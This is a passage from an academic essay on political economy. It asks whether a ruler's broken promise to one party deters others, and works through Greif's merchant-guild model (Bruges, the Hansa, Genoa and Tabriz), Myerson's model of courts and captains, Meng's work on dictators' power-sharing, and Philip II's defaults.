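Even a weak link can protect a dispensable party if the ruler needs enough other people. If a breach reduced the value of each of the nine useful relationships by 5%, the ruler would lose 40.5, far less than the 100 he gains. With twenty-five such relationships, he would lose 112.5, so he would pay. Guzman claimed only that reputation gives some added reason to comply. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, thought this put Guzman closer to sceptics such as Downs and Jones than his ambitions for the theory would suggest.

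### Onlookers who may become dispensable

Even if Downs and Jones are right, an onlooker has reason to worry when a ruler breaks a promise to a useless party, because the onlooker may become useless too. Downs and Jones noted that small states have the most to learn from how a partner treats others, since the partner probably values them no more than the ones it has already abandoned. The same is true of anyone who may stop being useful before the promise falls due. The fate of an old creditor therefore matters to a general who has been promised a pension, since he will have no army when he draws it, but not to a merchant who expects payment next week.

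Suppose an onlooker is certain that the ruler keeps faith with everyone he needs, but thinks there is only a 50% chance that he keeps faith with people he does not need. It also sees a 30% chance that the ruler will stop needing it before his promise to it falls due, so its risk of being cheated is 15%. Then the ruler robs an old creditor he no longer needs. The onlooker is now certain that he cheats people he does not need, and its risk doubles to 30%. If it stands to lose 4 for every 1 it could gain, it will deal only while the risk is below 20%, so it now refuses, even though it is still certain that he keeps faith with those he needs.

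The onlookers with the most reason to react may be the ones the ruler loses least by losing. A partner that will be useful forever is worth 90 to him, while one that will be useful for only three more periods is worth about 24. If only the short-term partners leave, the ruler loses about 98 when four of them go and still comes out ahead, so it takes the loss of five to deter him.

The restraint on the ruler is stronger when nobody knows whose promise will be broken next. If all nine onlookers think they might someday become dispensable, and the ruler needs long commitments from all of them, each will see a breach against the tenth as a case like their own. They can also protect themselves without leaving, for instance by asking for payment in advance, which also leaves the ruler worse off.

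### Telling the two views apart

The two views differ on how onlookers will react when the ruler clearly needs them, they expect him to go on needing them, and their agreements have little in common with the broken one. Edward I is a poor test case because Parliament already distrusted him. A better one would be a ruler with a good name who repudiates a debt to a creditor he no longer needs, at a time when he has enough money to keep his other promises. His reputation is general if his allies and merchants soon demand better security, and partial if only creditors in a similar position do.

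Onlookers sometimes react for reasons other than distrust. Downs and Jones distinguished a loss of trust from what they called a linkage penalty, in which states punish a breach in one area by withdrawing cooperation in another, as with the sanctions on Iraq for violating its agreement on weapons inspections. Distrustful states reduce cooperation where they expect the next breach to hurt them most, while states that want to force a change of behaviour reduce it where that will hurt the offender most. Thompson mentions that self-interested parties may also punish a violation because they fear others will copy it and cooperation will break down.

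Brewster's complaint about Guzman's theory applies to both sides. When the Bush administration violated world trade law by raising steel tariffs in 2002, the theory was compatible with the claim that this damaged American credibility in every kind of agreement, and also with the claim that it did so only in trade agreements about politically sensitive industries. Supporters of partial reputation can likewise protect their view from disproof by deciding after the event which cases were alike. To test the view fairly, researchers have to say beforehand what makes an onlooker's case similar, whether that is the type of contract, the nationality of the investor or how much the ruler still needs the onlooker.

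## The view that others react only when organised: foreign merchants

On both views so far, each onlooker decides alone whether to keep dealing with a ruler who has broken a promise. Avner Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast argued in 1994 that such separate decisions gave foreign merchants in medieval cities too little protection. They thought that once trade had grown large, a ruler would respect every merchant's rights only if the merchants had a guild that could call them all away at once. Greif repeats the argument in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, which defines a merchant guild as any organisation that supervised merchants abroad and had some power over them at home. In some Italian and German towns, the guild was virtually identical with the town government.

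### Why the last merchant is easy to cheat

Let x be the number of merchants who visit a city in one period, and f(x) the value of their trade. This value rises with x up to a peak at x*, which Greif calls the efficient volume. For each unit of trade, the city collects a toll τ and spends c protecting the merchants, who have their own costs of κ. An honest city therefore earns (τ − c)f(x) a period. If it leaves a fraction ε of the merchants unprotected, it saves εcf(x), and those merchants pay their tolls and costs but receive nothing from their trade.

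Let δ be the discount factor and γ = δ/(1 − δ) today's value of one unit in every later period. Under bilateral reputation, a city that cheats a fraction ε of its merchants once and is honest afterwards gets

f(x)(τ − c(1 − ε)) + γ(τ − c)f(x(1 − ε)).

Differentiating this at ε = 0 gives the city's gain from starting to cheat:

cf(x) − γ(τ − c)xf′(x),

where f′(x) is what one more merchant adds to trade. The first term is the saving on protection, and the second is the loss of future tolls. At x*, f′(x*) = 0, so only the saving remains, whatever toll the city charges.

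Suppose that x merchants do trade worth x(200 − x), which peaks at 10,000 with 100 merchants. The toll is 10%, protection costs 5%, and the discount factor is 0.6, so γ is 1.5. With 100 merchants, the city saves 5 by leaving one unprotected. If he leaves, the other 99 still do trade worth 9,999, so the city loses only 0.05 a period, worth 0.075 today. That is far less than the average value to the city of a merchant's future business, which is 7.5, or 750 for all 100.

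If news of the cheating reaches K times as many merchants as the city cheated, the second term is multiplied by K, but it is still zero at x*. However, Greif's proof treats each merchant as infinitely small, and news has more effect in a city with a finite number of merchants. In the example, the city would no longer gain by cheating the hundredth merchant if nine merchants in all stayed away. With 1,000 merchants, each a tenth of the size, 26 would have to stay away. An unorganised reaction can therefore deter cheating, but word of each abuse has to reach more people as the number of merchants grows.

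A boycott by merchants worked in Sicily around 1050. The ruler charged Jewish traders from North Africa, known as the Maghribis, a tariff of 10% rather than the 5% that Islamic law specified. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra tariff. But he had raised the tariff on all of them, so they did not need to hear about it from a few victims or decide whether to defend those victims.

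The model's result also depends on what the city saves by cheating. Von der Fehr and Harbord (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, point out that the hundredth merchant adds almost nothing to trade, yet in Greif's model the city saves as much by abandoning him as any other merchant. If it saved only 5% of what he adds, it would save 0.05 and lose 0.075, so bilateral reputation would be enough to protect him. They accept that the result holds if the city takes merchants' goods instead of failing to guard them, so the case for a guild is strongest where a ruler can rob visiting merchants.

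### Why an embargo undermines itself

Now suppose a guild announces an embargo when it discovers an abuse, and all the merchants stay away from then on. The city stays honest if

c ≤ γ(τ − c),

which holds in the example, since 0.05 is less than 0.075. The guild does not have to notice every abuse. Greif assumes only that the chance of an embargo is at least as large as the share of merchants the city cheats. If the city cheats one merchant in a hundred, it runs at least a 1% risk of losing 750. That costs it 7.5 on average, more than the 5 it saves.

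The merchants obey the embargo because they expect the city to cheat anyone who breaks it. The city expects every merchant to be gone by the next period whatever it does, so it has no reason to treat an embargo-breaker honestly. Greif found this implausible. A city desperate for trade would surely welcome embargo-breakers, and it could offer them terms they would have good reason to believe.

They could believe the city because each merchant is worth more to it when there are fewer of them. Fifty merchants in the example do trade worth 7,500. If one of them left, trade would fall by 101, which would cost the city about 7.6 in today's money, while cheating him would save it only 7.5. The city therefore keeps faith with all fifty without any guild to compel it. In general, the city can be trusted with y merchants acting separately if

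cf(y) ≤ γ(τ − c)yf′(y)

and the same holds for every smaller number. Greif calls the largest such number x′, and here it is 50.

So the city can cheat fifty merchants and keep the other fifty. It saves 250 on protection and loses future tolls worth 187.5, whereas a complete embargo would have cost it 750. A more patient city can still profit from cheating, because merchants who break the embargo can trust it more. With a discount factor of 0.9, x′ is 94, so the city could profitably cheat six merchants while keeping over 99% of its trade.

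When a ruler robs some foreign merchants, the others can become safer, because he needs those who remain more than he did before. Even merchants who know exactly what happened may therefore stay and take advantage of the victims' absence. On the view that a breach reveals character, by contrast, news of the robbery makes everyone else less safe.

To stop members from breaking an embargo, a guild needs power over them as well as news and a way to coordinate. Flemish rules of 1240 barred merchants who ignored the guild's decisions from selling, lodging or eating with the others, and set a fine of 5 shillings for anyone who broke the ban. When German towns embargoed Norway in 1284, they posted ships in the Danish straits to stop their own merchants from smuggling food to Norway. Greif thinks guilds more often relied on members' fear of losing valuable privileges at home, such as exemption from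 tolls and a monopoly on the town's retail trade.

### Bruges and the Germans

The best evidence for the model comes from Bruges, the leading market of northern Europe. German merchants there belonged to a Kontor, or trading office, which obtained privileges from the city in 1252. Any German merchant who came to Bruges could join it, and those present elected its six aldermen. But the Kontor could not punish merchants in their home towns, and it had no power over Germans who might come to Bruges during an embargo.

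Bruges kept violating the privileges. In 1280 the Germans and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to Aardenburg. They returned after two years of negotiation, under a new agreement. Bruges then ignored its agreement with the Germans but respected the rights of the other foreigners, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards.

If Bruges had a general reputation, its treatment of the Germans should have made the Italians and Spaniards trust it less, but Greif mentions no sign that they left again or traded less. Supporters of partial reputation could reply that the Italians had no reason to see the Germans' case as like their own, though all of them were foreign merchants who had negotiated for protection in the same city. If their cases differed in a way that mattered to Bruges, the difference was probably that the Italians, unlike the Germans, could organise an embargo.

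The Germans then became better organised. When Bremen refused to join the embargo on Norway in 1284, the other German towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. In 1307 the Germans left Bruges again, this time without the other foreigners. They returned in 1309, and Bruges kept the promises it made them. Flanders's trade grew for the next fifty years.

Around 1350 the war between England and France made merchants more expensive to protect, and Bruges would not compensate the Germans for their losses in Flanders. By then the German towns were forming the Hansa, a league whose first general assembly took control of the Bruges Kontor in 1356. Two years later the Hansa declared an embargo and threatened any town or merchant that disobeyed with permanent exclusion. Bruges tried to break the embargo by offering privileges to Kampen and Cologne. Kampen, which was outside the Hansa, accepted,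 but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges came to terms in 1360 with an agreement detailed enough to prevent one-sided readings.

The comparison is useful because the city and the kind of promise stayed much the same while the Germans' organisation changed. But it covers only one city, and Greif cites no instance of Germans breaking the embargo of 1280. His view that the Kontor was too weak to enforce the embargo therefore rests partly on how Bruges treated the Germans afterwards, which is what that weakness is supposed to explain.

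*On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) reports that later embargoes went less well. In 1377–78 the Kontor told German merchants to leave Bruges, but the city found out, arrested them and seized their goods, and the Kontor had to back down.

The Hansa declared another embargo in 1388. The Prussian towns, which had no direct stake in the dispute, refused to join and traded with Flanders throughout. After four years of negotiation the Hansa gave up many of its demands, but the incomplete embargo still won compensation from Bruges, which paid 11,100 Flemish pounds for the goods it had seized.

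### Genoa and Tabriz

Greif thinks Italian merchants had less trouble organising because each of their cities was large enough to matter to a foreign ruler and could discipline its own citizens. After 1340, for example, the ruler of Tabriz, on the trade route to the Persian Gulf, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants, and Genoa declared an embargo.

Tommaso Gentile, a Genoese merchant bound for China, fell ill in the Pamir mountains in 1343 and took the shortest way home, through Tabriz. His father had to explain this to Genoa's board of overseas trade. The board acquitted Gentile because illness had forced him to take that route and he had carried no merchandise.

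In 1344 the ruler of Tabriz sent ambassadors who promised compensation and better treatment. Genoa lifted the embargo, and its merchants returned in large numbers and were robbed again. Many of them died, and the losses came to 200,000 lire. Genoa could clearly enforce an embargo, but the promise it obtained this way was not safe to rely on. This is consistent with the model if the ruler cared too little about future trade.

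A later ruler of Tabriz invited the Genoese and the Venetians to return, but could not give them the guarantees they wanted, and they considered a mere promise too risky. In Greif's account, the merchants robbed after 1344 were Genoese. If the Venetians had not suffered too, they distrusted the later ruler because of an earlier ruler's breach, even though they did not belong to the victims' guild. That would fit either of the other two views better than this one, since the Venetians were also Italian merchants in Persia and could easily see the Genoese case as like their own.

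### What the guilds were for

Dessi and Ogilvie (2003) reject the whole account in *Social Capital and Collusion*. They point out that most merchant guilds were associations of local traders who never did much business abroad, so foreign rulers' promises cannot explain why guilds arose. They think guilds and rulers shared monopoly profits.

Suppose a town's trade can yield 100 in tax in a good year and 40 in a bad one. Both are equally likely, and the ruler cannot tell which it is. A tax collector can report a bad year every time, hand over 40 and keep the rest. A guild can instead pay 30 in advance and another 40 after the year's trading, whether the year was good or bad. The ruler then gets 70, the full average yield. Tax collectors were usually too poor to pay in advance. The guild can pay because the ruler lets it exclude outsiders and charge high prices, so its members and the ruler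 gain at the expense of customers and excluded merchants.

Greif asked why powerful rulers would help foreign merchants organise if guilds existed only to take a larger share of the profits. Dessi and Ogilvie answer that a foreign guild gave the ruler an alternative to a local guild that had become too strong. Local guilds often objected when rulers granted privileges to foreigners, as they did in Bruges and London.

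Greif also argues that guilds expanded trade, while a cartel would have restricted it. For example, Genoese trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before 1160. It rose to 1,057 lire after a 1161 agreement secured the merchants' property and slightly reduced their customs fee. The increase suggests that merchants cared about security, but it is weak evidence for guilds, because Greif attributes the ruler's good faith to his political alliance with Genoa.

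The two accounts are partly compatible. A guild that existed to share monopoly profits could still organise an embargo, and the profits gave its members something to lose if they broke it. In *Merchant Guilds, Taxation and Social Capital*, Dessí and Piccolo (2015) also explain local guilds by the revenue they raised, and they call their theory complementary to Greif's. They note that a merchant expelled from his home guild also lost his place in its branches abroad, which is the kind of penalty Greif's model needs.

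Dessi and Ogilvie's evidence on embargoes is more damaging. Most international trading centres had at least half a dozen foreign guilds, which were usually rivals. When the Pisans embargoed Sicily in 1137 after the ruler confiscated their goods, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. When the Venetians boycotted Alexandria and Beirut, smaller groups of merchants kept the trade going. Greif himself recounts that rivals also used violence, with Pisans attacking the Genoese quarter in Constantinople in 1162 and Venetians destroying it in 1171.

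A guild could not punish members of other guilds for breaking its embargo. Dessi and Ogilvie accept that a large guild acting alone could still hurt a ruler, especially if it controlled goods that he could not easily get elsewhere. The Germans did this at Bruges in 1307. A guild can therefore protect individual members the ruler does not need, but only as long as he needs the guild as a whole.

### Whether guilds had to punish their own members

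Von der Fehr and Harbord accept that guilds protected merchants but doubt that they did it by threatening members. Guilds usually demanded compensation for the victims before they would end an embargo, and Greif's model leaves this out. If a city can end an embargo by paying compensation, it has less reason to deal honestly with merchants who break it.

Suppose that the city in the example has cheated fifty merchants, and that the guild will end the embargo next period in return for about 417, which is worth 250 today and so cancels what the city saved by cheating. Fifty other merchants offer to break the embargo. Dealing honestly with them for ever is worth 937.5 to the city, 375 now and the rest later. But the city could instead collect their tolls of 750, leave them unprotected and then settle with the guild. This would be worth 1,250, after the city paid the compensation and regained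 its full trade. The fifty merchants should therefore expect to be cheated, so they stay at home and the guild does not have to punish anyone.

The record of expulsions supports von der Fehr and Harbord. Bremen is the only town that the Hansa expelled for refusing to join an embargo, and its merchants traded successfully outside the league for the next 74 years, using their own connections in Scandinavia, Flanders and England. The Hansa chose not to expel the Prussian towns in 1388. When Cologne openly defied another embargo on Flanders in 1451, the Hansa narrowed the embargo. Expulsions would also be rare if the threat of them worked, but towns that openly defied the Hansa cannot have feared it much.

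Foreign merchants also received compensation in many cases. Bruges paid German merchants at least ten times between 1360 and 1498, including 8,000 Flemish pounds in 1438 after Germans were murdered at Sluis. In 1407 the English government negotiated compensation for Hanseatic merchants robbed by pirates, to avert an embargo that would have closed the continent to English cloth.

But in von der Fehr and Harbord's model nobody should want to break an embargo, and in practice people did. Kampen took the terms that Bruges offered in 1358, and the Prussians kept trading with Flanders for four years. They would hardly have done so if they had expected the city to rob them before settling with the Hansa. In these cases embargo-breakers seem to have trusted the city, as Greif feared they would, and neither the prospect of a settlement nor the threat of exclusion stopped them. Von der Fehr and Harbord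 themselves think German towns joined embargoes when it was in their interest. These breaches are also hard to reconcile with Greif's account, since he thinks the Hansa had solved its discipline problem by the mid-fourteenth century.

In von der Fehr and Harbord's model, the guild still has to limit its membership. If it defended every merchant who came, more would arrive until none of them made a profit, and trade would grow beyond its most valuable level. The guild therefore calls an embargo only on behalf of members, and the city protects members and cheats everyone else. Members also have a reason to keep the guild small, because each earns more when there are fewer of them. Many real guilds became harder to join as their privileges grew more valuable, and membership often passed from father to eldest son. A merchant the city could do without was safest inside a guild, but its members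 had little reason to admit him unless they needed him.

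## The view that others react only when organised: a leader's supporters

Rulers also make promises to the people who put them in power. A leader fighting for a throne needs many captains to bring troops into battle, but he can pay most of them only after he wins, when he may be able to govern without them. Myerson argued that captains who foresee this will not fight for him unless he has a court, a forum where his supporters learn how he treats each of them and can turn against him together.

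Myerson explains how a ruler can govern without his captains by imagining two peasants who reach the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. Each therefore does best to accept the recognised ruler's decision, as long as he expects the other to accept it too. The ruler can charge for such decisions and needs no army to enforce them, so he needs his captains again only when a challenger appears.

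### What captains cost

If a leader has n captains and his rival has m, the leader's chance of winning is

p = n^s / (n^s + m^s),

where s measures how much numbers matter. In Myerson's worked example s is 1.5, so a leader with twice as many captains as his rival wins about 74% of the time.

The ruler collects revenue of R a year, and challengers arrive at random, λ times a year on average. Each battle costs a captain c. Everyone discounts the future at a yearly rate δ. In the example, R is 90, c is 5, λ is 0.2 (one challenge every five years on average) and δ is 0.05, which is equivalent to a yearly discount factor of about 0.95.

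A captain bears the cost of a battle at once, but goes on drawing his pay of y a year only if his leader wins. The lowest pay for which he will fight is

y = c(δ + λ)/p.

With 30 captains on each side, p is 0.5 and the minimum pay is 2.5. At that pay, a captain's position is worth 10 to him in peacetime, so a 50% chance of keeping it just covers the battle's cost of 5.

The value of power to the leader in peacetime is

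V = (R − ny)/(δ + λ − λp).

The numerator is what he has left each year after paying his captains. The denominator is his impatience, δ, plus his yearly risk of losing a battle, λ(1 − p). Thirty captains cost him 75 of his 90, leaving 15, so V is 15/0.15, or 100.

### Absolute leaders, weak courts and strong courts

An absolute leader's captains cannot learn how he treats the others. If he stops paying one of the 30, that captain deserts him, and his chance of winning the next battle falls from 50% to 48.7%. The other 29 do not find out and keep fighting for 2.5 each. The leader's position is now worth about 115 instead of 100, so each captain on his own costs more than he is worth, like the last merchant in a crowded city. The leader gains even more by cheating all of them, because he then keeps the whole 90 a year until the next challenger defeats him, which is worth R/(δ + λ), or 360.

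Captains who foresee this will not join him. An absolute leader can still recruit when armies are small, because each captain then affects the result more. In the example, he can keep about 13 captains against a rival with 12, but none against rivals with more than 12.03 (the model allows fractions of a captain).

In a weak court, all the captains hear of a breach and none of them fights for the leader again. He can no longer cheat one captain and keep the rest, but he can cheat them all and still have 360. He therefore pays them only if V is at least 360, which requires their total pay to be at most a fraction pλ/(δ + λ) of his revenue. At even odds this limit is 40%, while 30 captains cost him 83%. In the example, no weak court can support a force against rivals with more than 16.13 captains. The limit on pay is lower when challenges are rarer, and at even odds it would be 25% if challengers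 came once every twenty years.

In a strong court, a general loss of confidence brings the leader down at once. Cheating would leave him with nothing, so he keeps his promises as long as V is above zero.

| | Who reacts to a breach against one captain | What the leader has left if he cheats everyone | Rivals against whom he can raise a force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute leader | Only that captain | 360 | Up to 12.03 captains |
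| Weak court | All captains, when the next challenger comes | 360 | Up to 16.13 |
| Strong court | All captains, immediately | 0 | Up to about 38 |

The other captains can learn of a breach from the captain who was cheated. Myerson points out that a captain has an interest in complaining only if he really has been cheated. A captain who still receives his pay would lose a position worth 10 if he brought down the leader, while a cheated captain has nothing left to lose. Even if he says nothing, the others may infer from his absence from court that something is wrong. Feudal oaths commonly required a vassal to give his lord counsel as well as aid, which could mean attending court regularly.

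### Why a leader would choose to be bound

A leader with a strong court whose rival has 30 captains does best to bring 30 himself. Before the battle, his prospects are then worth 50, because he has an even chance of winning a position worth 100. With 20 captains they would be worth about 37, because he would probably lose, and with 40 about 35, because he would have to pay so many people. Thirty is therefore an equilibrium, since each leader wants to bring 30 captains if every other leader does. A leader who refuses to be bound, whether he is absolute or has a weak court, can recruit nobody against 30 captains, so his prospects are worth nothing.

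A leader therefore gains by giving his supporters the power to remove him, even though it costs him 83% of his revenue. Supporters must also believe that enough others will join. A leader could not attract six captains to oppose 30, even by sharing out everything he would collect, because his chance of winning would be too small.

Once the leader has won, he no longer prefers to have a court, because his position would be worth 360 instead of 100 if he could dissolve it without falling from power. Myerson's argument explains why he would create a court, but the court will survive only if he is also unable to get rid of it.

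### Captains who can be replaced

An absolute leader who could replace captains without any loss would pay none of them. If he cheated one, he would hire another before the next battle and be just as strong. New recruits would realise that he could do the same to them, so nobody would fight for him.

Making recruitment expensive solves part of the problem. Myerson shows that an absolute leader can keep the small forces described above if he has to pay each new captain y/λ in advance, the average total pay between one challenge and the next. At 2.5 a year, this is 12.5, or five years' pay. A leader who planned to dismiss a captain after the battle would not want to pay so much for him, so the payment is a sign that the leader means to keep him.

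The existing members of a court must control recruitment. A new captain can count on their protection only once they accept him, and if the leader could recruit freely, he would have no reason to pay them for past service. A captain's protection therefore does not depend on his own usefulness. The leader pays even a captain who is old and easy to replace, as long as the others would react to his mistreatment.

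### Whom the court protects

The model leaves open whose mistreatment the court will punish. Myerson says this depends on the courtiers' shared expectations, and that a leader may be able to cheat people they regard as aliens without damaging his reputation at court. Edward I's expulsion of the Jews fits this description, since Parliament paid him for it. Shared expectations can also protect outsiders. If a leader has regularly proclaimed his obedience to a constitution while gathering supporters, they may react to a violation of it as if he had cheated one of them.

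Courtiers may also want to keep their number small. A court that can make the leader pay each member 2.5 could demand more, and at the extreme they would rule as an oligarchy and share the revenue equally. Every new member would then take a full share, so the courtiers, like members of a guild, would have a reason to exclude people they could otherwise protect. In the example, competing oligarchies settle on 18 members each instead of 30.

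### Dividing and packing a court

The leader in the example would do best in peacetime with about 23 captains. The remaining captains would ask for about 3.1 each because their chance of winning had fallen, but the leader's position would still rise in value from 100 to about 108.6. The 23 would also gain, since the value of each captain's position would rise from 10 to about 12.4. The leader and most of his court could therefore profit by cheating the other seven captains.

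In Myerson's equilibrium the 23 would desert the leader anyway, because each expects the others to do so. But Myerson also assumes that a leader can shape his supporters' expectations with speeches before their first battle. If he can still do this after winning, he may persuade the 23 that they will all stay. He would have difficulty at the next challenge, when he would want 30 captains again and the new recruits might know what had happened to the last seven.

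Bandeira examines a related danger in a model of a legislature that guards a ruler's promise about taxes. The ruler can bribe members to let him break the promise or repress those who vote against him. Members oppose him because one of them will take his place if he falls. If 50 of 100 members must agree, 51 can block him. Each of the 51 would have a 1 in 51 chance of succeeding him, so he must offer each of 50 members 1/51 of the throne's value, or about 98% of it in total. If he needed only one vote, 1% would be enough. If he needed all 100, bribery would be far too expensive, but a single member could block him, and he could repress that member instead. The safest rules therefore require a number of votes between these extremes, and large legislatures are harder to subvert than small ones.

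A legislature packed with weak members gives no such protection. Bandeira calls members weak if they could never replace the ruler and he can repress them without harm to himself. They gain nothing by opposing him, so adding more of them does not make the promise safer. Even the strong members protect taxpayers only because they want the ruler's job. The model also assumes that a ruler who breaks his promise on taxes loses power at the end of the period, together with everyone who supported him. It therefore assumes part of the punishment that a real court would have to organise.

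### Rivals with real power

A leader's court is strong if it can quickly produce a challenger. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a dictator only when they give other members of the elite access to state power, for instance as vice president or minister of defence. Someone in such a post can build a following, and others know whom to rally around if the leader breaks his promises.

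Many dictators have institutions without such rivals. Mobutu Sese Seko made Congo a one-party state but purged its elites at will. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008 autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87% of the time and authoritarian regimes had a legislature 85% of the time. The existence of a forum is therefore weak evidence of how safe its members are.

She compares Tanzania and Guinea, both of which had a single party, a legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania's constitution came to limit presidents to two terms and name the vice president as successor, and its presidents regularly filled the main cabinet posts. In Guinea, Sékou Touré did away with the posts of prime minister and defence minister for over half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, the army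 seized power, disbanded the party and dissolved the assembly. Tanzania's ruling party has survived several changes of president. The comparison is mainly evidence about which regimes outlive their founders, and only indirectly about which leaders keep their promises.

Meng expects leaders who come to power weak to accept such rivals. In her model, a leader and the elite divide a sum of 1 in each of two periods, and the elite can rebel instead of accepting the leader's offer. Suppose a rebellion now would succeed with probability 0.85 and fighting destroys a tenth of what there is to divide. Rebellion is then worth 1.53 to the elite over the two periods. The leader can offer at most 1 in the first period. The elite expects to be weaker in the second, when its chance of success could be anything from 0 to 0.9, so that period is worth only about 0.41 to it. Together these are less than 1.53,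 so to prevent a rebellion the leader has to appoint people to posts that raise the elite's minimum chance in the second period from 0 to about 0.28. If the elite's chance of success at the start were below 0.78, with the other figures unchanged, the leader would give up no power.

Her main cases are Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire. Ahmadou Ahidjo, an unpopular president who owed his position to the French, gave important posts to other politicians, and in 1975 he appointed Paul Biya prime minister and constitutional successor. Félix Houphouët-Boigny, the hero of his country's independence, left the vice presidency vacant for most of his rule. The contrast fits her argument, but she also reports that politicians who opposed Ahidjo were left without office, so it is unclear how far his appointments bound him. Houphouët-Boigny stayed in power for 33 years, which suggests that a popular leader may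 not need a strong court. Myerson's argument applies best to leaders who have to win support with promises.

Myerson acknowledges that Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their own courtiers, and he compares them to absolute leaders whose supporters could not coordinate. He reasons that nobody would knowingly have helped such a man to power, so he treats these cases as exceptions in which early supporters misjudged their leader. But many dictators have faced little restraint, so supporters may often misjudge their leaders.

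### After the victory

Meng's model assumes that a leader who has given away power cannot take it back, and she leaves others to explain how leaders remove such limits. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that promises to share power through institutions are not credible where institutions are weak, because a ruler can easily close a legislature or fill it with lackeys. Supporters who have their own troops can enforce a promise, but they can also overthrow a ruler who has kept it. That risk gives even an honest ruler a reason to divide his supporters. Meng and colleagues cite research on imperial China, where many emperors deliberately divided an elite that might have acted together against them.

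Luo (2023), in *Self-Enforcing Power Dynamics*, models a ruler who repeatedly gets chances to increase his power, measured by his probability of defeating the opposition in a fight. He may take less power than he could if the opposition would fight him for taking more. This restraint is possible only when the most he could take is neither very large nor very small. Even then, mutual suspicion can end it. If the opposition expects him to take the most he could, it attacks while it still can, and if he expects an attack anyway, he has no reason to hold back.

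Boix and Svolik (2009) also doubt that shared expectations are enough. They argue that institutions help a dictator share power only when his allies can credibly threaten to rebel, and that this depends more on the allies' political opportunities than on coordinating their beliefs. A court that has lost its troops might therefore agree unanimously that the ruler had cheated one of its members and still be unable to act.

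A ruler with no challengers still needs officials to carry out his orders. Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model soldiers and police who may face punishment for illegal acts after the ruler falls. The more each expects the others to stall, the more likely the ruler seems to fall, and the riskier it seems to obey. Widely known laws can help by telling officials which orders their colleagues are likely to resist. Such resistance might protect a captain whom the ruler wants to imprison or kill, but it is less likely to protect his pay, because stopping it requires little effort from anyone.

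There is little evidence on whether courts protect supporters. Meng studied 46 African countries between 1960 and 2010 and found that leaders who started out weak faced fewer coup attempts and lasted longer if they accepted limits on their power. Hecht (2025) writes in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival* that empirical support "remains limited" for the idea that legislatures help autocrats commit to sharing power with insiders.

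Rebel movements that win power are perhaps the closest real equivalent to Myerson's captains. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that rebel leaders in long wars must give their commanders real control to win battles, and that their history together makes promises between them credible after victory. Such regimes are typically very durable. But a commander who still has troops may be safe because the leader fears him, whether or not the other commanders would defend him. A better test of whether commanders protect a colleague the leader no longer needs would be how these regimes treat commanders who have lost their troops.

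## Whether other creditors and investors react to a default

Defaults are the easiest broken promises to study, because lenders record what a state owes them and then set an interest rate on new loans to it. But a higher rate after a default may come only from the lenders who lost money. A reputation spillover would show in the reactions of others, such as a creditor the government went on paying or a foreign firm that never lent to it. Many studies measure only the government's later borrowing costs, which can reflect the reactions of both groups.

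### A banker the king kept paying

Philip II, king of Spain from 1556 to 1598, was almost always at war. He borrowed by issuing long-term bonds secured on Castile's taxes and by taking short-term loans from bankers, most of them Genoese. He stopped paying the bankers four times but never rescheduled the bonds. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, collected 438 of the short-term contracts, signed between 1566 and 1600 and worth 83.2 million ducats in total. The king's revenue averaged 6.6 million ducats a year.

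In September 1575 Philip stopped payment on 12.3 million ducats of short-term debt but exempted the Fugger, a banking family from Augsburg. He needed them to move money to his army in Flanders, so he kept servicing the nearly two million ducats he owed them. The Fugger were therefore onlookers to a default on their rivals' loans.

The Fuggers' agent in Spain, Tomás Miller, proposed a new loan to pay the troops. In September 1576 Hans Fugger wrote to his brother Marx that they had to stop Miller. He feared that the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and, whenever the family refused a demand, threaten to treat it like the Genoese. The default led the Fuggers to stop making new loans to Philip until 1580, but they kept transferring money for him and handled about half of what reached Flanders through bankers during the suspension.

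The letter is rare direct evidence of how an onlooker reasoned. Hans Fugger expected the king to treat him as he had treated other bankers, as both the general and the partial view predict. The letter doesn't show which view is right, because Fugger's position was so similar to that of the Genoese.

### Why a lender who breaks ranks may lose his money

Hans Fugger could also have had good reason to refuse even if the default had taught him nothing about the king. Kletzer and Wright's *Sovereign Debt as Intertemporal Barter* (1998) shows how a lender who deals with a defaulter can become its next victim. It answers Bulow and Rogoff, in whose model a defaulter saves with bankers who are bound by their contracts. In Kletzer and Wright's model, every payment is voluntary, including the bankers'.

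Suppose a country with an unsteady income defaults on lender A, who then stops lending until the country pays him enough to give him the whole gain from starting again. This ban can be as short as one period. It is easier to believe than a permanent ban, which A and the country would both want to abandon so that they could share the gains from new loans.

Suppose a country has defaulted on lender A, and lender B lends it 40 in a bad year, expecting 44 back in the next good one. Future loans are worth 60 to the country, whichever lender provides them. When the 44 falls due, A offers to resume lending in return for only 30. The country would gain 16 by paying B and 30 by paying A, so it pays A. If B offers to settle for 25, A can ask for 20. B foresees this, so it never lends. Kletzer and Wright call the strategy "cheat the cheater" because the borrower defaults on any lender who breaks the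 ban on lending to a country in default.

Nobody in this model learns anything about the borrower's character, so a refusal by other lenders is weak evidence that a breach reveals a hidden type. The lenders don't need a guild to punish one another, but they do have to share expectations about who lends to whom, and the other lenders have to know that A has a claim. Kletzer and Wright suggest that when no court can compel the parties, the main use of a simple loan contract may be to let other lenders know who the first lender is.

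The mechanism gives less protection to a creditor the country no longer needs. Lender A wins the country back because he still has money to lend. A creditor with nothing left to lend cannot do this, so he would depend on other lenders to refuse new loans until the country had paid him. All the lenders in the model have the same resources, so it does not show whether they would refuse.

Drelichman and Voth think the Fugger did not lend because they knew they were useful to Philip only while the Genoese stayed away. On their reading, his needs were too great for one family, so he would eventually have to settle with the Genoese, and the Fugger would then lose everything. Hans Fugger's letter supports this only in part. He plainly expected a default, but the reason he gave was that the king's demands would never end.

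### How the Genoese stayed together

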